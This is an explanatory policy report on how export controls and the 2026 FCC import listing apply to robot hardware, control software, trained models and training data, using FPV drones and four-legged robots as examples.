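# Export controls on robot hardware and on robot control software: where a control can limit military use

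## What a robot is made of and how export controls work

An export control requires a government licence before a listed item can leave a country or pass to certain buyers. Governments apply these controls to weapons and to dual-use items, which are goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. Civilian robots and drones are dual-use. Hobbyists race small camera drones that armies also use as cheap munitions, and a four-legged robot that inspects a refinery can also enter a building ahead of soldiers.

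An export control on robots can require a licence for the whole machine, a motor, a chip, a program, a file of trained model weights, or the recordings used to train the model. That choice determines which sellers the rule covers and how easily a buyer can get around it. A first-person-view (FPV) drone and a four-legged robot serve as examples throughout.

### Two machines, taken apart

An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from its camera in goggles. Most have a carbon-fibre frame with four arms and a motor and propeller at the end of each. The motors are the drone's actuators, which are devices that turn energy into movement. A lithium battery powers them. One radio receives the pilot's commands and another sends the video back.

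A drone is made flyable by its flight controller, a small circuit board with a program on it. The pilot's sticks set a rate of rotation, a gyroscope on the board measures the actual rate, and the program speeds up or slows down individual motors to reduce the difference. The program repeats this loop thousands of times a second, and the loop is the same whether the drone carries a camera or explosives.

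A basic FPV drone uses no machine learning, because the pilot watches the video feed and makes the decisions. Some military versions add a second computer that runs a learned vision model, which can keep the drone on its target after the radio link fails.

A four-legged robot about the size of a dog usually has twelve powered joints, three to a leg. Many are integrated joints, single modules that combine a motor, a gearbox, a position sensor and drive electronics. The robot also carries cameras, motion sensors and often a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its radio link is typically Wi-Fi or a mobile-phone connection.

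Walking often depends on a trained policy, a learned model that turns sensor readings and instructions into movement commands. Developers mostly train walking policies in simulation. A simulated copy of the robot tries to cross random terrain a huge number of times and is scored on whether it stays upright and goes where it should. The training program adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. The output is a file of numbers, the model's weights. On the real robot, the policy might issue new joint targets about fifty times a second, and the electronics in each joint run a faster loop to reach them. For tasks such as opening a door with an arm, developers also use teleoperation data, recordings of people steering robots through the task.

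| Part | FPV drone | Four-legged robot | Physical good or file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | Carbon-fibre plate with four arms | Metal or plastic body and legs | Good |
| Actuators | Four motors with propellers | Usually twelve joints | Good |
| Battery | Small lithium pack | Larger lithium pack | Good |
| Sensors | Camera, gyroscope | Cameras, motion and joint sensors, often lidar | Good |
| Radio link | Command receiver, video transmitter | Wi-Fi or mobile modem | Good, with software inside |
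| On-board computer | Flight controller | One or more larger computers | Good |
| Control software | Stabilising program | Balance, navigation and remote-command programs | File |
| Trained policy | None in the basic version | Walking model, sometimes others | File |
| Training data | None in the basic version | Simulation runs, teleoperation recordings | File |

Customs officers can inspect, weigh and count motors at the border, but a file can be sent abroad in seconds, and the sender keeps a copy. Software can also be sent separately from the hardware, so a robot can leave the factory with a basic walking program and receive much better control software by download a year later. The buyer of a robot normally never gets the data used to train it, so a control on that data would affect who can build a competing robot but do little to limit who can use the existing one.

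### How a control list sorts things

A control list is the official list of items that need an export licence. About forty states coordinate their lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on common lists for arms and dual-use items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs the American list under the Export Administration Regulations.

According to BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*, the list has ten subject categories, such as electronics, navigation, and aerospace. Each category has the same five groups: equipment and components, test and production equipment, materials, software, and technology. "Technology" here means only the know-how needed to develop, produce, or use an item, such as drawings, methods, or technical help.

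Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on why it is controlled and where it is going. Each entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and a separate chart shows which reasons apply to which countries. BIS gives the example of a hypothetical item worth $10,000 being exported to Chad. The chart shows that national security controls apply to Chad, so the exporter needs a licence or an exception. The exception for low-value shipments has a $5,000 limit, so the exporter would need a licence or a different exception.

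Many ordinary goods match no entry. According to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the official online text, an unlisted item may still need a licence if it is going to a restricted user, use or destination. A licence requirement that depends on who will use an item, or for what, is an end-use control. This may be the only control a government can apply to a cheap drone motor with no entry of its own, and it works only if the seller knows or can find out who the customer really is.

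BIS can also add a temporary entry while it decides where an item belongs. In January 2020 it did this for software that trains a neural network to recognise objects in aerial and satellite imagery. The entry in the eCFR covers only programs with all of four features, one of which is a graphical interface for picking out objects in the images, and it had an expiry date of January 2023. This is a precedent, though a narrow one, for listing a tool that produces trained models.

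### One robot, several legal items

Suppose an American company sells its four-legged robot abroad, and every part of it meets an entry on the list. The robot and its joints are equipment, and the rig that tests the joints at the factory is production equipment. The control program is software, and the drawings and methods for making the joints are technology. The company has to classify each of these separately, and a licence to ship the robot does not cover the rest.

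The general notes in the eCFR allow an exporter to supply a licensed machine with the minimum know-how and machine-readable code for installing, operating, maintaining or repairing it. They exclude know-how for developing or producing it, so the buyer can have the maintenance manual but not instructions for making the joints. Know-how required for a controlled product stays under control even when it could also be used for a lesser product, so an exporter cannot release the drawings just because the customer plans to build only the lesser product.

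The exporter has to check any information-security function against the separate encryption entries, even when it is only one component of a larger product. A robot whose mechanical parts are not controlled may therefore still need review because of the encryption in its radio.

The largest gap in the controls is published material. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* generally excludes software and know-how that anyone may obtain and pass on, for instance from a public website. An open-source flight-control program is clearly excluded, and a walking policy whose developer has posted the weights for anyone to download appears to be too. But some encryption software stays under the rules after publication, and so do files that are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a firearm or its frame or receiver. The firearm exception shows that a government can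 keep a published file under control by writing a rule for it, though the rule may not stop people from downloading the file.

### What counts as an export

Shipping goods to another country is an export, and so is emailing a file there. US rules still apply afterwards, because BIS keeps authority over American-origin items wherever they are. Sending an item from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and a change of user or use within one foreign country is a transfer. These transactions do not always need a licence, but the exporter has to check whether they do.

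A machine made outside the US can fall under US export rules because of the American parts in it. For example, a robot built in Germany that sells for €40,000 and contains €8,000 worth of controlled American parts has an American share of 20%. This is below the 25% threshold for most destinations, so the rules do not cover the robot. The threshold drops to 10% for a short list of countries under the heaviest US restrictions, so the rules do cover the same robot if it is going to one of them. If a machine is going to a country under a US arms embargo, any amount of certain military-derived parts brings it under the rules. Separate rules cover some foreign products that contain no American parts but were made using particular American know-how, software or factory equipment.

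The rules for software again differ from those for hardware. The percentage threshold can cover some American programs when they are installed in a foreign robot, but BIS does not allow it to apply when the maker sends the same program separately, for example as an update. A licence key has the same classification as whatever it unlocks. If an export licence becomes necessary after the sale, for example because the US has blacklisted the customer, later renewal keys need one too. This gives a government some control over subscription-based robots that are already abroad, at least where the maker controls the keys.

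BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, usually called a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to object code, the compiled version of a program that a computer runs. Release can happen through conversation or visual inspection, and the export counts as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a US national laboratory, lists reading plans and some hands-on training as examples of release.

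A foreign person in the United States can generally operate an item controlled under these regulations without an export licence, according to the University of Pittsburgh's guidance, *Export (EAR 734.2(b)(1) and ITAR 120.17)*. A visiting foreign student could therefore drive a controlled robot dog, but the lab might need a licence to show the student the joint's production drawings or the controller's source code.

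### Import bans do a different job

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, acted against foreign-made mobile robots. The measure is a national-security rule but not an export control, because it limits what Americans can buy rather than what others can obtain.

The FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, a register of equipment that security agencies have found to pose an unacceptable risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list cannot get it.

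The law firm Steptoe reproduces the definition in Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. A covered robot is a mobile machine that moves on the ground, works at a distance from its operator and weighs over 4.4 lb (2 kg), including any docking station. It must also contain all of the following:

- a sensor that perceives its surroundings;
- a wired or wireless network link of at least 200 kilobits per second;
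- software that controls navigation, data collection or remote command, whether it runs on the robot or elsewhere, and including "AI or machine-learning model weights".

Our four-legged robot easily meets the definition. The FPV drone does not, because the definition excludes aircraft, which have had their own entry since December 2025. It also excludes fixed factory arms, medical robots and road vehicles. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that household machines such as robot vacuums and lawn mowers count if they meet the definition. Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) reports that in August the FCC added that warehouse vehicles on predefined paths may count too.

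The government gave two reasons, dependence on foreign supply chains and cybersecurity. The FCC quotes a warning that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" the robots or use them to spy on Americans. There was evidence for the cybersecurity concern. K&L Gates lists a flaw found in early 2026 that exposed camera feeds, audio and home maps from thousands of household robots, a 2025 attack that could take over one robot and look for others nearby, and a report of a possible pre-installed backdoor in four-legged models. These are all risks to the people who own the robots or live near them, and the government's reasons did not include what a foreign army might do with the same machines.

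The test for "foreign-produced" fits the supply-chain reason better than the security one. The listing does not cover a robot if its maker manufactures it in the United States and American components exceed 65% of total component cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Cleary Trade Watch points out that robots from allied countries get no special treatment. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that the place of design is not part of the test. An American-built robot running foreign software could therefore pass, even though hacking was one of the main complaints. Software origin matters only when a maker asks the Department of War for an individual exemption.

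The listing is also weak on parts. The drone entry covers "UAS Critical Components" (parts for uncrewed aircraft systems), according to Wiley Rein's *In Unexpected First-of-Its-Kind Action FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, but the robot entry has no equivalent. Sidley says the robot entry does not cover an actuator or battery sold alone, though foreign parts still count towards the cost calculation. The ban applies only to new models. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops can go on selling models the FCC has already authorised, owners can keep what they have, and federal agencies' purchases are unaffected.

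The listing therefore does almost nothing directly to deny robots to a foreign military. It might hurt Chinese manufacturers by closing off a market, but the Morningstar analyst Kangyuxiao Li told Chan (2026), in *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, that it would not materially slow China's humanoid development, given the country's manufacturing base and other export markets. According to the same report, roughly 15,000 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in 2025. The Chinese firms Unitree and AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000, while American makers such as Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer. A US licence requirement for complete humanoids would therefore have applied to very few machines. China, which introduced its own robot controls in November 2026, could withhold far more of the supply.

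## Deciding what to deny and testing each input for leverage

The military effect of withholding robots depends on who has to go without, what they wanted the robots for, and how many they need. China's large share of robot supply is therefore not enough to show that withholding robots would weaken an army. The useful measure is leverage, which compares how much military capability a control denies, delays or makes more expensive with the burden it places on civilian users. Nobody can estimate leverage until a government has named a target, a capability and a quantity.

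### Target, capability and quantity

Governments have skipped this step before. In July 1999 the US government relaxed its export controls on computers because it believed the machines had become too widely available to control. According to *Export Controls*, testimony given in 2000 by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, officials had not defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", or stated which security interests the limits protected. The auditors could not tell whether the new limits were justified. The think tank CNAS (2024) similarly argued that American chip controls needed a more explicit strategy.

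*Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009) identifies three assumptions behind international export controls: that governments can know whom to target, define the item, and control its transfer. With robots, even the target is harder to identify than it looks, because the same motor might go to a state at war, a sanctioned state or an armed group, and these buyers have very different needs.

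An armed group may want only ten FPV drones. These need forty motors, which fit in one parcel, and no export control will reliably stop one parcel. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, point out that only a few well-resourced actors can produce nuclear or biological weapons, while any motivated person or group can build a mobile weapon from commercial parts and open designs. The Islamic State has misused shop-bought drones and free software for almost a decade. A million drones need four million motors, so a state at war that uses drones on that scale, as Ukraine does, depends on factories, freight and suppliers who know they have a very large customer.

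The capability matters just as much, because it determines which parts to examine. A government worried about long-range strikes has little reason to restrict small camera drones that fly a few kilometres. If it is worried about drones that keep attacking after they lose their radio link, it should examine the second computer and the vision model, since drones with and without this ability use the same motors.

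The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) already gives governments a checklist for judging a state's build-up of conventional weapons. The questions include whether the purchase would bring a new capability to the region, and whether the quantity is larger than the state plausibly needs, which might mean that it plans to pass the goods on or copy them. For ammunition, another question is whether the purchase would let the state keep fighting for much longer. This question also suits FPV drones, because they get used up like ammunition.

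For a control to be effective, the buyer must also be able to use the item. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a study of American computer controls in the 1990s, made this one of its three premises. A supercomputer is little use to an army without scientists to program it. Learning to fly an FPV drone is much easier, so nearly all buyers meet this condition.

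A control therefore needs a goal that an official can test, such as "keep this state from fielding more than 50,000 FPV drones a month over the next year." "Limit the military use of drones" is too vague to design or judge a control by.

### The argument from computing power

The best-developed account of which inputs a government can control comes from AI policy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the inputs to AI development and concluded that computing power, or "compute", was the easiest to govern. Their argument has two parts. Compute matters, because developers have reliably got more capable models by using more of it. Governing it is also feasible, because of four properties:

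- **Detectability:** training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power.
- **Excludability:** whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published file.
- **Quantifiability:** officials can count chips and measure how many operations each performs per second.
- **Concentrated supply:** one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only ASML makes.

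Sastry and colleagues rated each input, and the resulting trained model, on all four. Their ratings are judgements about advanced AI development in general, not robots.

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
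| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

They also acknowledge that specialised military AI that needs little compute could still be dangerous, and that governments will probably need other ways to deal with it. Much of the software on a drone or a walking robot is of this kind, so we can apply the questions behind their ratings to robots but not the ratings themselves.

### Five tests for a robot input

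For any input to a robot, whether a part, a program or a dataset, a government can ask:

1. **Necessity:** does the target need this input for the named capability, or would something worse do?
2. **Concentration:** do a few suppliers make most of it, in countries that would join the control?
3. **Countability:** can customs officers see it, recognise it and count it at a border?
4. **Replacement:** how fast, and at what price, could the target get a substitute in the quantity it needs?
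5. **Separability:** can a rule catch military use without catching civilian use as well?

Necessity comes from the first half of the compute argument, and concentration carries over directly. Countability combines detectability with quantifiability. Excludability matters for both countability and replacement, because a buyer who can copy a file has a perfect substitute at almost no cost, and customs officers do not see the copy arrive. Replacement also draws on Sastry and colleagues' point that chip supply is inelastic, meaning that output cannot rise quickly when demand does. Separability comes from their advice not to control consumer chips.

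The Wassenaar states use similar criteria to choose dual-use items, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page still posts them beside the lists agreed in 2025. An item should be a major or key element of a military capability. States then consider whether buyers can get it elsewhere, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether it can be specified clearly and objectively. Separability appears only in the criteria for the stricter Sensitive List, in a note that excludes components in general commercial use from that list.

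**Necessity** is harder to establish for robots than for chips, because a developer of leading AI models always wants more compute, while a robot joint only has to be good enough. *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (Bethel, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a specification can treat a part as essential when it only reflects one supplier's design. Nobody has systematically measured how much play in the gears, uneven torque or sensor wear a robot's control software can absorb before the robot fails at its task. If it can absorb a lot, an army can use cheap joints, and a control on precise ones denies it little. Software has made up for weaker hardware in AI too. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how China's Tencent trained a leading language model on chips that American rules still allowed.

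**Concentration** also differs between chips and robot parts. A few firms in the United States and allied countries carry out the key steps in chipmaking, while robot parts often come from countries over which the government designing the control has no authority. According to Bethel and colleagues, nobody currently winds humanoid-robot motors in the United States, and batteries, cameras and on-board computers often come from abroad too. An American licence requirement has little effect on a motor that a Chinese factory sells to a Russian buyer.

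Counting suppliers can make a supply look less concentrated than it is, because two motor makers in different countries may buy from the same firm several steps up the supply chain. Dallas (2024) warns of error in the other direction, saying that officials who judge American power by market share and foreign availability may become overconfident about what they can force others to do.

**Countability** is high for large AI systems, because they occupy industrial buildings and use as much power as a town. FPV drones can be built in a rented room, and their motors can be mailed with hobby goods, so an officer can count the motors only by opening the right parcel. Files are even harder to count. The United States once restricted strong encryption as a munition, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how academic papers and open-source programs spread it anyway, until the government had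 dismantled most of the restrictions by 2000.

Even a perfect count at the border shows only where goods go first, and motors are no easier to track after that than chips are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip export rules assume officials can check end use after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either.

**Replacement** already has a legal definition in the United States, under the name "foreign availability". Under the rules in the eCFR, an item qualifies if a country can actually get it from a non-American source, at comparable quality and in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. The quantity that is sufficient depends on the buyer. A state building 200,000 FPV drones a month needs 800,000 motors, so a foreign workshop that can offer 10,000 does not defeat the control, although it could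 easily supply an armed group that wants forty.

Chipmaking is very slow to replace, as the most advanced lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Motors are simpler, but building a whole supply base for them still takes time. Bethel and colleagues note that the American effort to scale up domestic drone production dates from 2020 and is still incomplete. That timeline may overstate how long an army would need, because American manufacturers are trying to match world prices, while an army at war can accept a worse motor at several times the price.

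Robots probably differ most from chips in **separability**. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, so a rule could restrict them and leave nearly all the others alone, though CNAS considers the line between data-centre and consumer chips partly intractable. With small drones, there is often no line between military and civilian inputs. Righetti and Boulanin report that Ukrainian makers of attack drones widely use Betaflight, an open-source flight-control program written for civilian aircraft. An inspector can guess what highly enriched uranium is for, but a shipment of drone motors could be going to a racing club or an army.

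Trained models have the same problem. Gupta and colleagues observe that a model built to find illegal fishing boats can also find military vessels. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, go further and argue that AI has no distinctive hardware or software that a government could restrict without also restricting ordinary computing. They propose controlling training data instead. Their argument is about AI in general, so it does not rule out separating some purely mechanical parts, but it gives good reason to doubt that "military AI software" could work as a category on a control list.

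A very bad result on one test outweighs good results on the others. A motor that every drone needs gives no leverage if the target can replace it within a week. The same is true of performance thresholds. *Building on the Basics*, another 1990s study of computer controls, found that governments could not effectively control exports of some systems, and tried to establish the performance level below which controls fail. A workable threshold has to be above that level and below what the military use requires. If the military can manage with something too common to control, no threshold will work. Test results also go out of date, and Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing controlled items and thresholds at least once a year.

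### Price and delay: a worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose an FPV drone costs $500 to build, of which $60 goes on motors, and an export control triples the price of the motors. If a part makes up a share *s* of unit cost *C*, and its price rises to *m* times the old one, the new unit cost is:

*C* × (1 + *s* × (*m* − 1))

Here *s* is 60/500, or 0.12, and *m* is 3. The new cost is $500 × (1 + 0.12 × 2) = $620, an increase of 24%.

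An army with a fixed budget of $100 million a month could buy 200,000 drones before the control and about 161,000 after it. But an army at war may well find another $24 million a month to keep buying 200,000. If the next-cheapest weapon for the same job costs $3,000, the drone is still much cheaper. To double the drone's cost through the motors alone, the control would have to raise the price of a set of motors from $60 to $560.

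Raising the price of a part has more effect when the part accounts for a larger share of the machine's price. Bethel and colleagues report that the Chinese company Unitree has cut the price of its four-legged robots from $45,000 to under $2,000 in six years. If joints made up half the price of a $2,000 robot, tripling their price would bring the robot to $4,000. The robot's price would double but still be far below the $74,500 at which Boston Dynamics' Spot went on sale.

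Civilian buyers face the higher price too, and many are more likely than the military to stop buying. Bethel and colleagues mention public safety agencies, which may find drones for spotting wildfires unaffordable well before a domestic alternative exists. A control that works only by raising prices can therefore stop fire agencies from buying drones without stopping the military.

Now suppose the factories cannot get enough motors at any price for four months, and output falls by 30% from 200,000 drones a month. The army receives 560,000 drones over that period instead of 800,000, a loss of 200,000 × 0.30 × 4 = 240,000.

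The price calculation misses this loss because it assumes that a buyer who pays more always gets the part. During a shortage, paying more mostly determines which buyers get the existing motors, until someone builds the capacity to make more. A year later, new suppliers may have brought the price most of the way back down, and the control will look like a failure if judged by price. But the army was still short of drones for four months, and later deliveries could not help in battles fought during that time.

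The figure of 240,000 holds only if the drone makers had no spare motors. Gupta and colleagues describe Chinese companies stockpiling chips whenever they expected a new restriction, and drone makers can do the same with motors. A stored month's supply of 800,000 motors would be enough for 200,000 of the missing drones, cutting the loss to 40,000. Factories could also make up the full 240,000 later by running 10% above their old rate for a year.

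This kind of control is also hard to use twice. Sastry and colleagues expect that denying chips to China will strengthen its incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement, and a drone maker that has been through one shortage has the same reason to find a second source of motors. The restriction is likely to hurt the target most if it comes with little warning, while the target is using up drones quickly. A year's notice would give the target time to stockpile.

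## What the Wassenaar lists catch and what they miss

The Wassenaar lists have an entry for robots, but hardly any robot now on sale meets its criteria. The lists have no legal force until a member state copies them into its own law, so it is practical to read them through a national list. The British list is convenient because letters in its margin show which international group each entry came from. The wording discussed here comes mainly from the UK government's *UK Military List* (2025), a December 2025 compilation that also contains the dual-use list.

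### The robot entries

An exporter has to start with the definition of "robot", which is narrower than everyday usage. It covers a "manipulation mechanism", in other words something like an arm, that meets four conditions:

- it is multifunctional;
- it can position or orient material, parts, tools or special devices through variable movements in three dimensions;
- it has at least three servo-devices, the powered drives that move its joints;
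- its user can program it, either through a computer or by leading it through a movement that it then repeats.

The definition leaves out machines that people can operate only by hand or remote control, and several kinds of simple automation, such as warehouse stacker cranes.

The dual-use entry, 2B007, covers a robot only if it also meets one of three criteria:

- its maker specially designed it to meet national safety standards for "potentially explosive munitions environments";
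- its maker specially designed or rated it to withstand a total radiation dose above 5,000 gray, measured in silicon, without losing performance;
- its maker specially designed it to operate above 30,000 metres.

That radiation dose is roughly a thousand times the lethal dose for a person, and the altitude is nearly three times that of a cruising airliner. The entry also covers specially designed controllers and "end-effectors", which are grippers and other tools at the end of a robot's arm.

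These criteria make sense for the factory arms and hazardous-site robots they were written for. The entry sits in the category for materials processing, between measuring machines and rotary tables for machine tools. Two related entries come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear goods. Entry 2B207 adds robots built to safety standards for handling high explosives. Entry 2B225 covers remote manipulators that reach through or over the wall of a hot cell, a shielded room for radioactive material, if the wall is at least 0.6 metres thick. Entry 2B225 is one of the few places where the dual-use list covers an arm that a person steers remotely.

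Paragraph (a) of 2B007, now marked "Not used", once covered robots that could process full three-dimensional images in real time and use the result to write or change their own programs. Modern robots do something close to this with their cameras and lidar. The Wassenaar states dropped the paragraph during the 2010s, probably because depth cameras and fast processors had become common. It was the only criterion that described perception, and it was gone before legged robots became a commercial product.

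The military list has its own robot entry, ML17.e. According to the May edition of the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), it covers robots, controllers and end-effectors that are specially designed for military use, that combine hydraulic lines protected against punctures from ballistic fragments with hydraulic fluid whose flash point is above 566°C, or that are specially designed or rated for an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that destroys electronics.

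### A humanoid and a robot dog against the text

An electric humanoid sold to factories, with two arms, working hands and a programming kit for customers, easily meets the definition of "robot". But it meets none of the criteria in 2B007, because it isn't designed for munitions plants, heavy radiation or the stratosphere. It also falls outside ML17.e, because its maker designed it for factory work and it has no hydraulic lines to protect and no rating for an electromagnetic pulse. Even Boston Dynamics, whose Atlas was the best-known hydraulic humanoid, switched to an electric version in 2024.

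The four-legged robot may not count as a robot under the definition, because without an arm it has nothing that looks like a manipulation mechanism. An official could argue that the robot dog "orients" its camera and that the camera is a "special device", but the dog would still have to meet one of the criteria. A dog with a programmable arm on its back probably fits the definition, but it fails the same criteria as the humanoid. Some inspection dogs have safety certificates for the explosive gases in refineries, but this does not bring them under the control, because the text refers to munitions and a note also releases robots designed for paint-spraying booths.

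| Entry | Main condition | Factory humanoid | Inspection robot dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of "robot" | Programmable manipulation mechanism | Usually met | Met only with an arm, if at all |
| 2B007 | Munitions safety, radiation hardening or extreme altitude | Not met | Not met |
| 2B207 | Safety standards for high explosives | Not met | Not met |
| 2B225 | Reaches past a thick hot-cell wall | Not met | Not met |
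| ML17.e | Military design, protected hydraulics or pulse rating | Not met | Not met |

These answers stay the same if an army buys either machine from the ordinary catalogue, because ML17.e depends on what the maker designed the robot for and omits the word "modified", which appears in many other military entries. The answer is different for a robot dog that a company develops for soldiers from the start. Without an arm, it may still fall outside ML17.e, but the military list's entry for ground vehicles specially designed or modified for military use fits it better. The list also covers "gun-mountings", defined as fixtures designed to mount a gun on a vehicle, aircraft, vessel or structure, so a gun mount can need a licence even when the robot under it does not.

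2B007 does very well on the previous section's separability test, because few civilian buyers need a radiation-hardened robot. It does badly on the necessity test, because a robot can look inside a building, carry supplies or hold a camera for a soldier without any of the three listed features.

The marine category shows that the Wassenaar states can describe a robot by what it does. Entry 8A002 covers robots specially designed for underwater use if, for example, they steer themselves with sensors that measure force, distance or touch. Many humanoids on sale have such sensors, but the list does not apply this criterion to robots on land. Copying it into 2B007 would catch many robots, including collaborative arms that use force sensing to avoid hurting people in ordinary factories.

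Another ambiguity in the definition matters more as robots come to depend on trained policies. The UK government defines "user-accessible programmability" as a facility for inserting, changing or replacing programs, and the May edition excludes the mere "entry of parameters". Suppose a maker locks the robot's programs but lets customers load new model weights. New weights can completely change what the robot does, yet engineers routinely call weights "parameters". An exporter could argue that such a robot has no user-accessible programmability and therefore falls outside the definition of a robot. The exclusion was meant for inputs such as a dial or a speed setting, so a licensing officer might well reject the argument, but the text does not settle it.

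### Listed parts inside an unlisted robot

A robot that no robot entry covers can still contain parts that have their own entries, such as some thermal cameras, navigation units and processors. A general note to the dual-use list stops exporters from avoiding the controls on such a part by shipping it inside an uncontrolled machine. The machine needs a licence if the listed part is its "principal element" and can feasibly be removed or used for something else.

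Suppose a $20,000 robot dog carries a thermal camera that is on the list. The camera is unlikely to be the principal element if it accounts for $2,000 of the price, but it probably is if it accounts for $14,000 and comes off with four screws. For most goods the note gives no percentage, and officials weigh quantity, value, know-how and any special circumstances. Only the computer category sets a threshold, which is more than 35% of the system's total value.

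This note can catch an expensive sensor on a cheap robot. It has no effect on motors and joints, because the lists have no entry for an ordinary electric joint.

### Software depends on the hardware entry

The dual-use software and technology entries for robots refer back to the equipment entries. Entry 2D001 covers software specially designed or modified to develop, produce or use a robot listed in 2B007. Entry 2D201 covers software specially designed for using the explosives-handling robots in 2B207. Entries 2E001 and 2E002 cover the know-how to develop and produce listed equipment.

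None of these entries therefore covers a balance program for the factory humanoid, however good the program is, because the humanoid is not listed. If the company adapted the program for a radiation-hardened version of the robot, 2D001 would cover the adapted program, even if the walking skill were identical in both.

The know-how entries cover even less. They apply only to technology "required" for a listed item, which the list defines as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance. For the radiation-hardened humanoid, that portion is the methods for shielding and hardening its electronics. The company can share its methods for making the robot walk, because they are not responsible for its radiation resistance.

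The military list has a more useful software entry, ML21.c, which covers software specially designed or modified to enable unlisted equipment to perform the military functions of listed equipment. If a civilian robot leaves the factory with harmless software and gets a military upgrade a year later, the upgrade is on the list even though the robot isn't. ML21.d covers any other software specially designed or modified for military use.

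These military entries still depend on the developer's intent. They cover a program written to guide a robot dog onto a military target, but not one written to make a robot dog follow a person for filming or security patrols, even though an army may find the second program just as useful. The entries therefore usually catch defence contractors' software but often miss general-purpose robot software.

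### What the general notes release

Even a well-written software entry would miss much of what robots run on. The General Software Note overrides every software control in dual-use categories 1 to 9. It releases software that meets any one of these conditions:

- shops sell it from stock to anyone, including online, and users can install it without much help from the supplier;
- it is "in the public domain";
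- it is the minimum compiled code for an item whose export the government has already authorised, an allowance that the American rules also make.

The retail condition could exempt a drone-planning program that anyone can buy online and install without help, but not a fleet-management system that needs the supplier's engineers on site. An optional upgrade that adds new abilities to a listed robot is hard to describe as minimum code.

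The Wassenaar lists define technology or software as "in the public domain" if it is available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and copyright does not count as such a restriction. Open-source licences rely on copyright, so Betaflight qualifies even though its developers have kept their rights.

Published model weights appear to qualify for the exemption, as they do under the American rules. The exemption covers both software and technology, so it doesn't matter which of the two a file of weights counts as. The case is harder when a developer approves each applicant and makes them promise not to share the weights. That looks like a restriction on dissemination, unless the promise is only a term of a copyright licence.

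The General Software Note exempts software that is already public. It does not make clear whether a developer needs a licence to upload listed code that is still unpublished, and national authorities differ on this. The note applies only to the dual-use categories, so it does not exempt military software under ML21, which has separate rules.

The General Software Note overrides the list entries, so a new entry for walking policies would not cover published ones unless the Wassenaar states also wrote an exception to the note, as they have for encryption. The note's retail and minimum-code conditions do not release information-security software, although the public-domain condition still does in the British text. American law on published code differs in some details, which the section on control software covers.

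### The dispute over "intrusion software"

The Wassenaar states have already tried to control software by describing what it does. In December 2013 they added controls aimed at commercial spyware, after reports that European companies had sold it to governments that used it against dissidents.

The controls rest on a definition of "intrusion software", which is still in the UK government's list. The definition covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that it executes instructions from outside.

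The Wassenaar states listed the systems and programs for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, along with the know-how for developing it. They did not list intrusion software itself, so a traveller with an infected laptop would not be exporting a listed item.

Security researchers objected that defenders do all of this too. To show that a flaw is serious, a researcher often writes code that gets past a device's protections and runs a harmless instruction, then explains the method to the device's maker. If the maker is abroad, the explanation could count as listed know-how. Companies that test their clients' networks routinely use programs that generate such code.

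The dispute became serious in May 2015, when BIS proposed American rules to implement the new list entries. It received more than 250 comments, many of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences because its engineers discuss flaws across borders in emails, bug reports and meetings. Later that year, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a Tokyo phone-hacking contest, which was meant to get flaws repaired, because moving contestants' submissions between countries was legally complex.

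The US government shelved its rule and went back to the other Wassenaar states, which agreed a narrower text in December 2017. They limited the equipment and software entries to the generation, "command and control", or delivery of intrusion software. They exempted programs that only provide authorised software updates, as well as know-how exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it) or "cyber incident response". The United States adopted the narrower text in 2021, eight years after the original decision.

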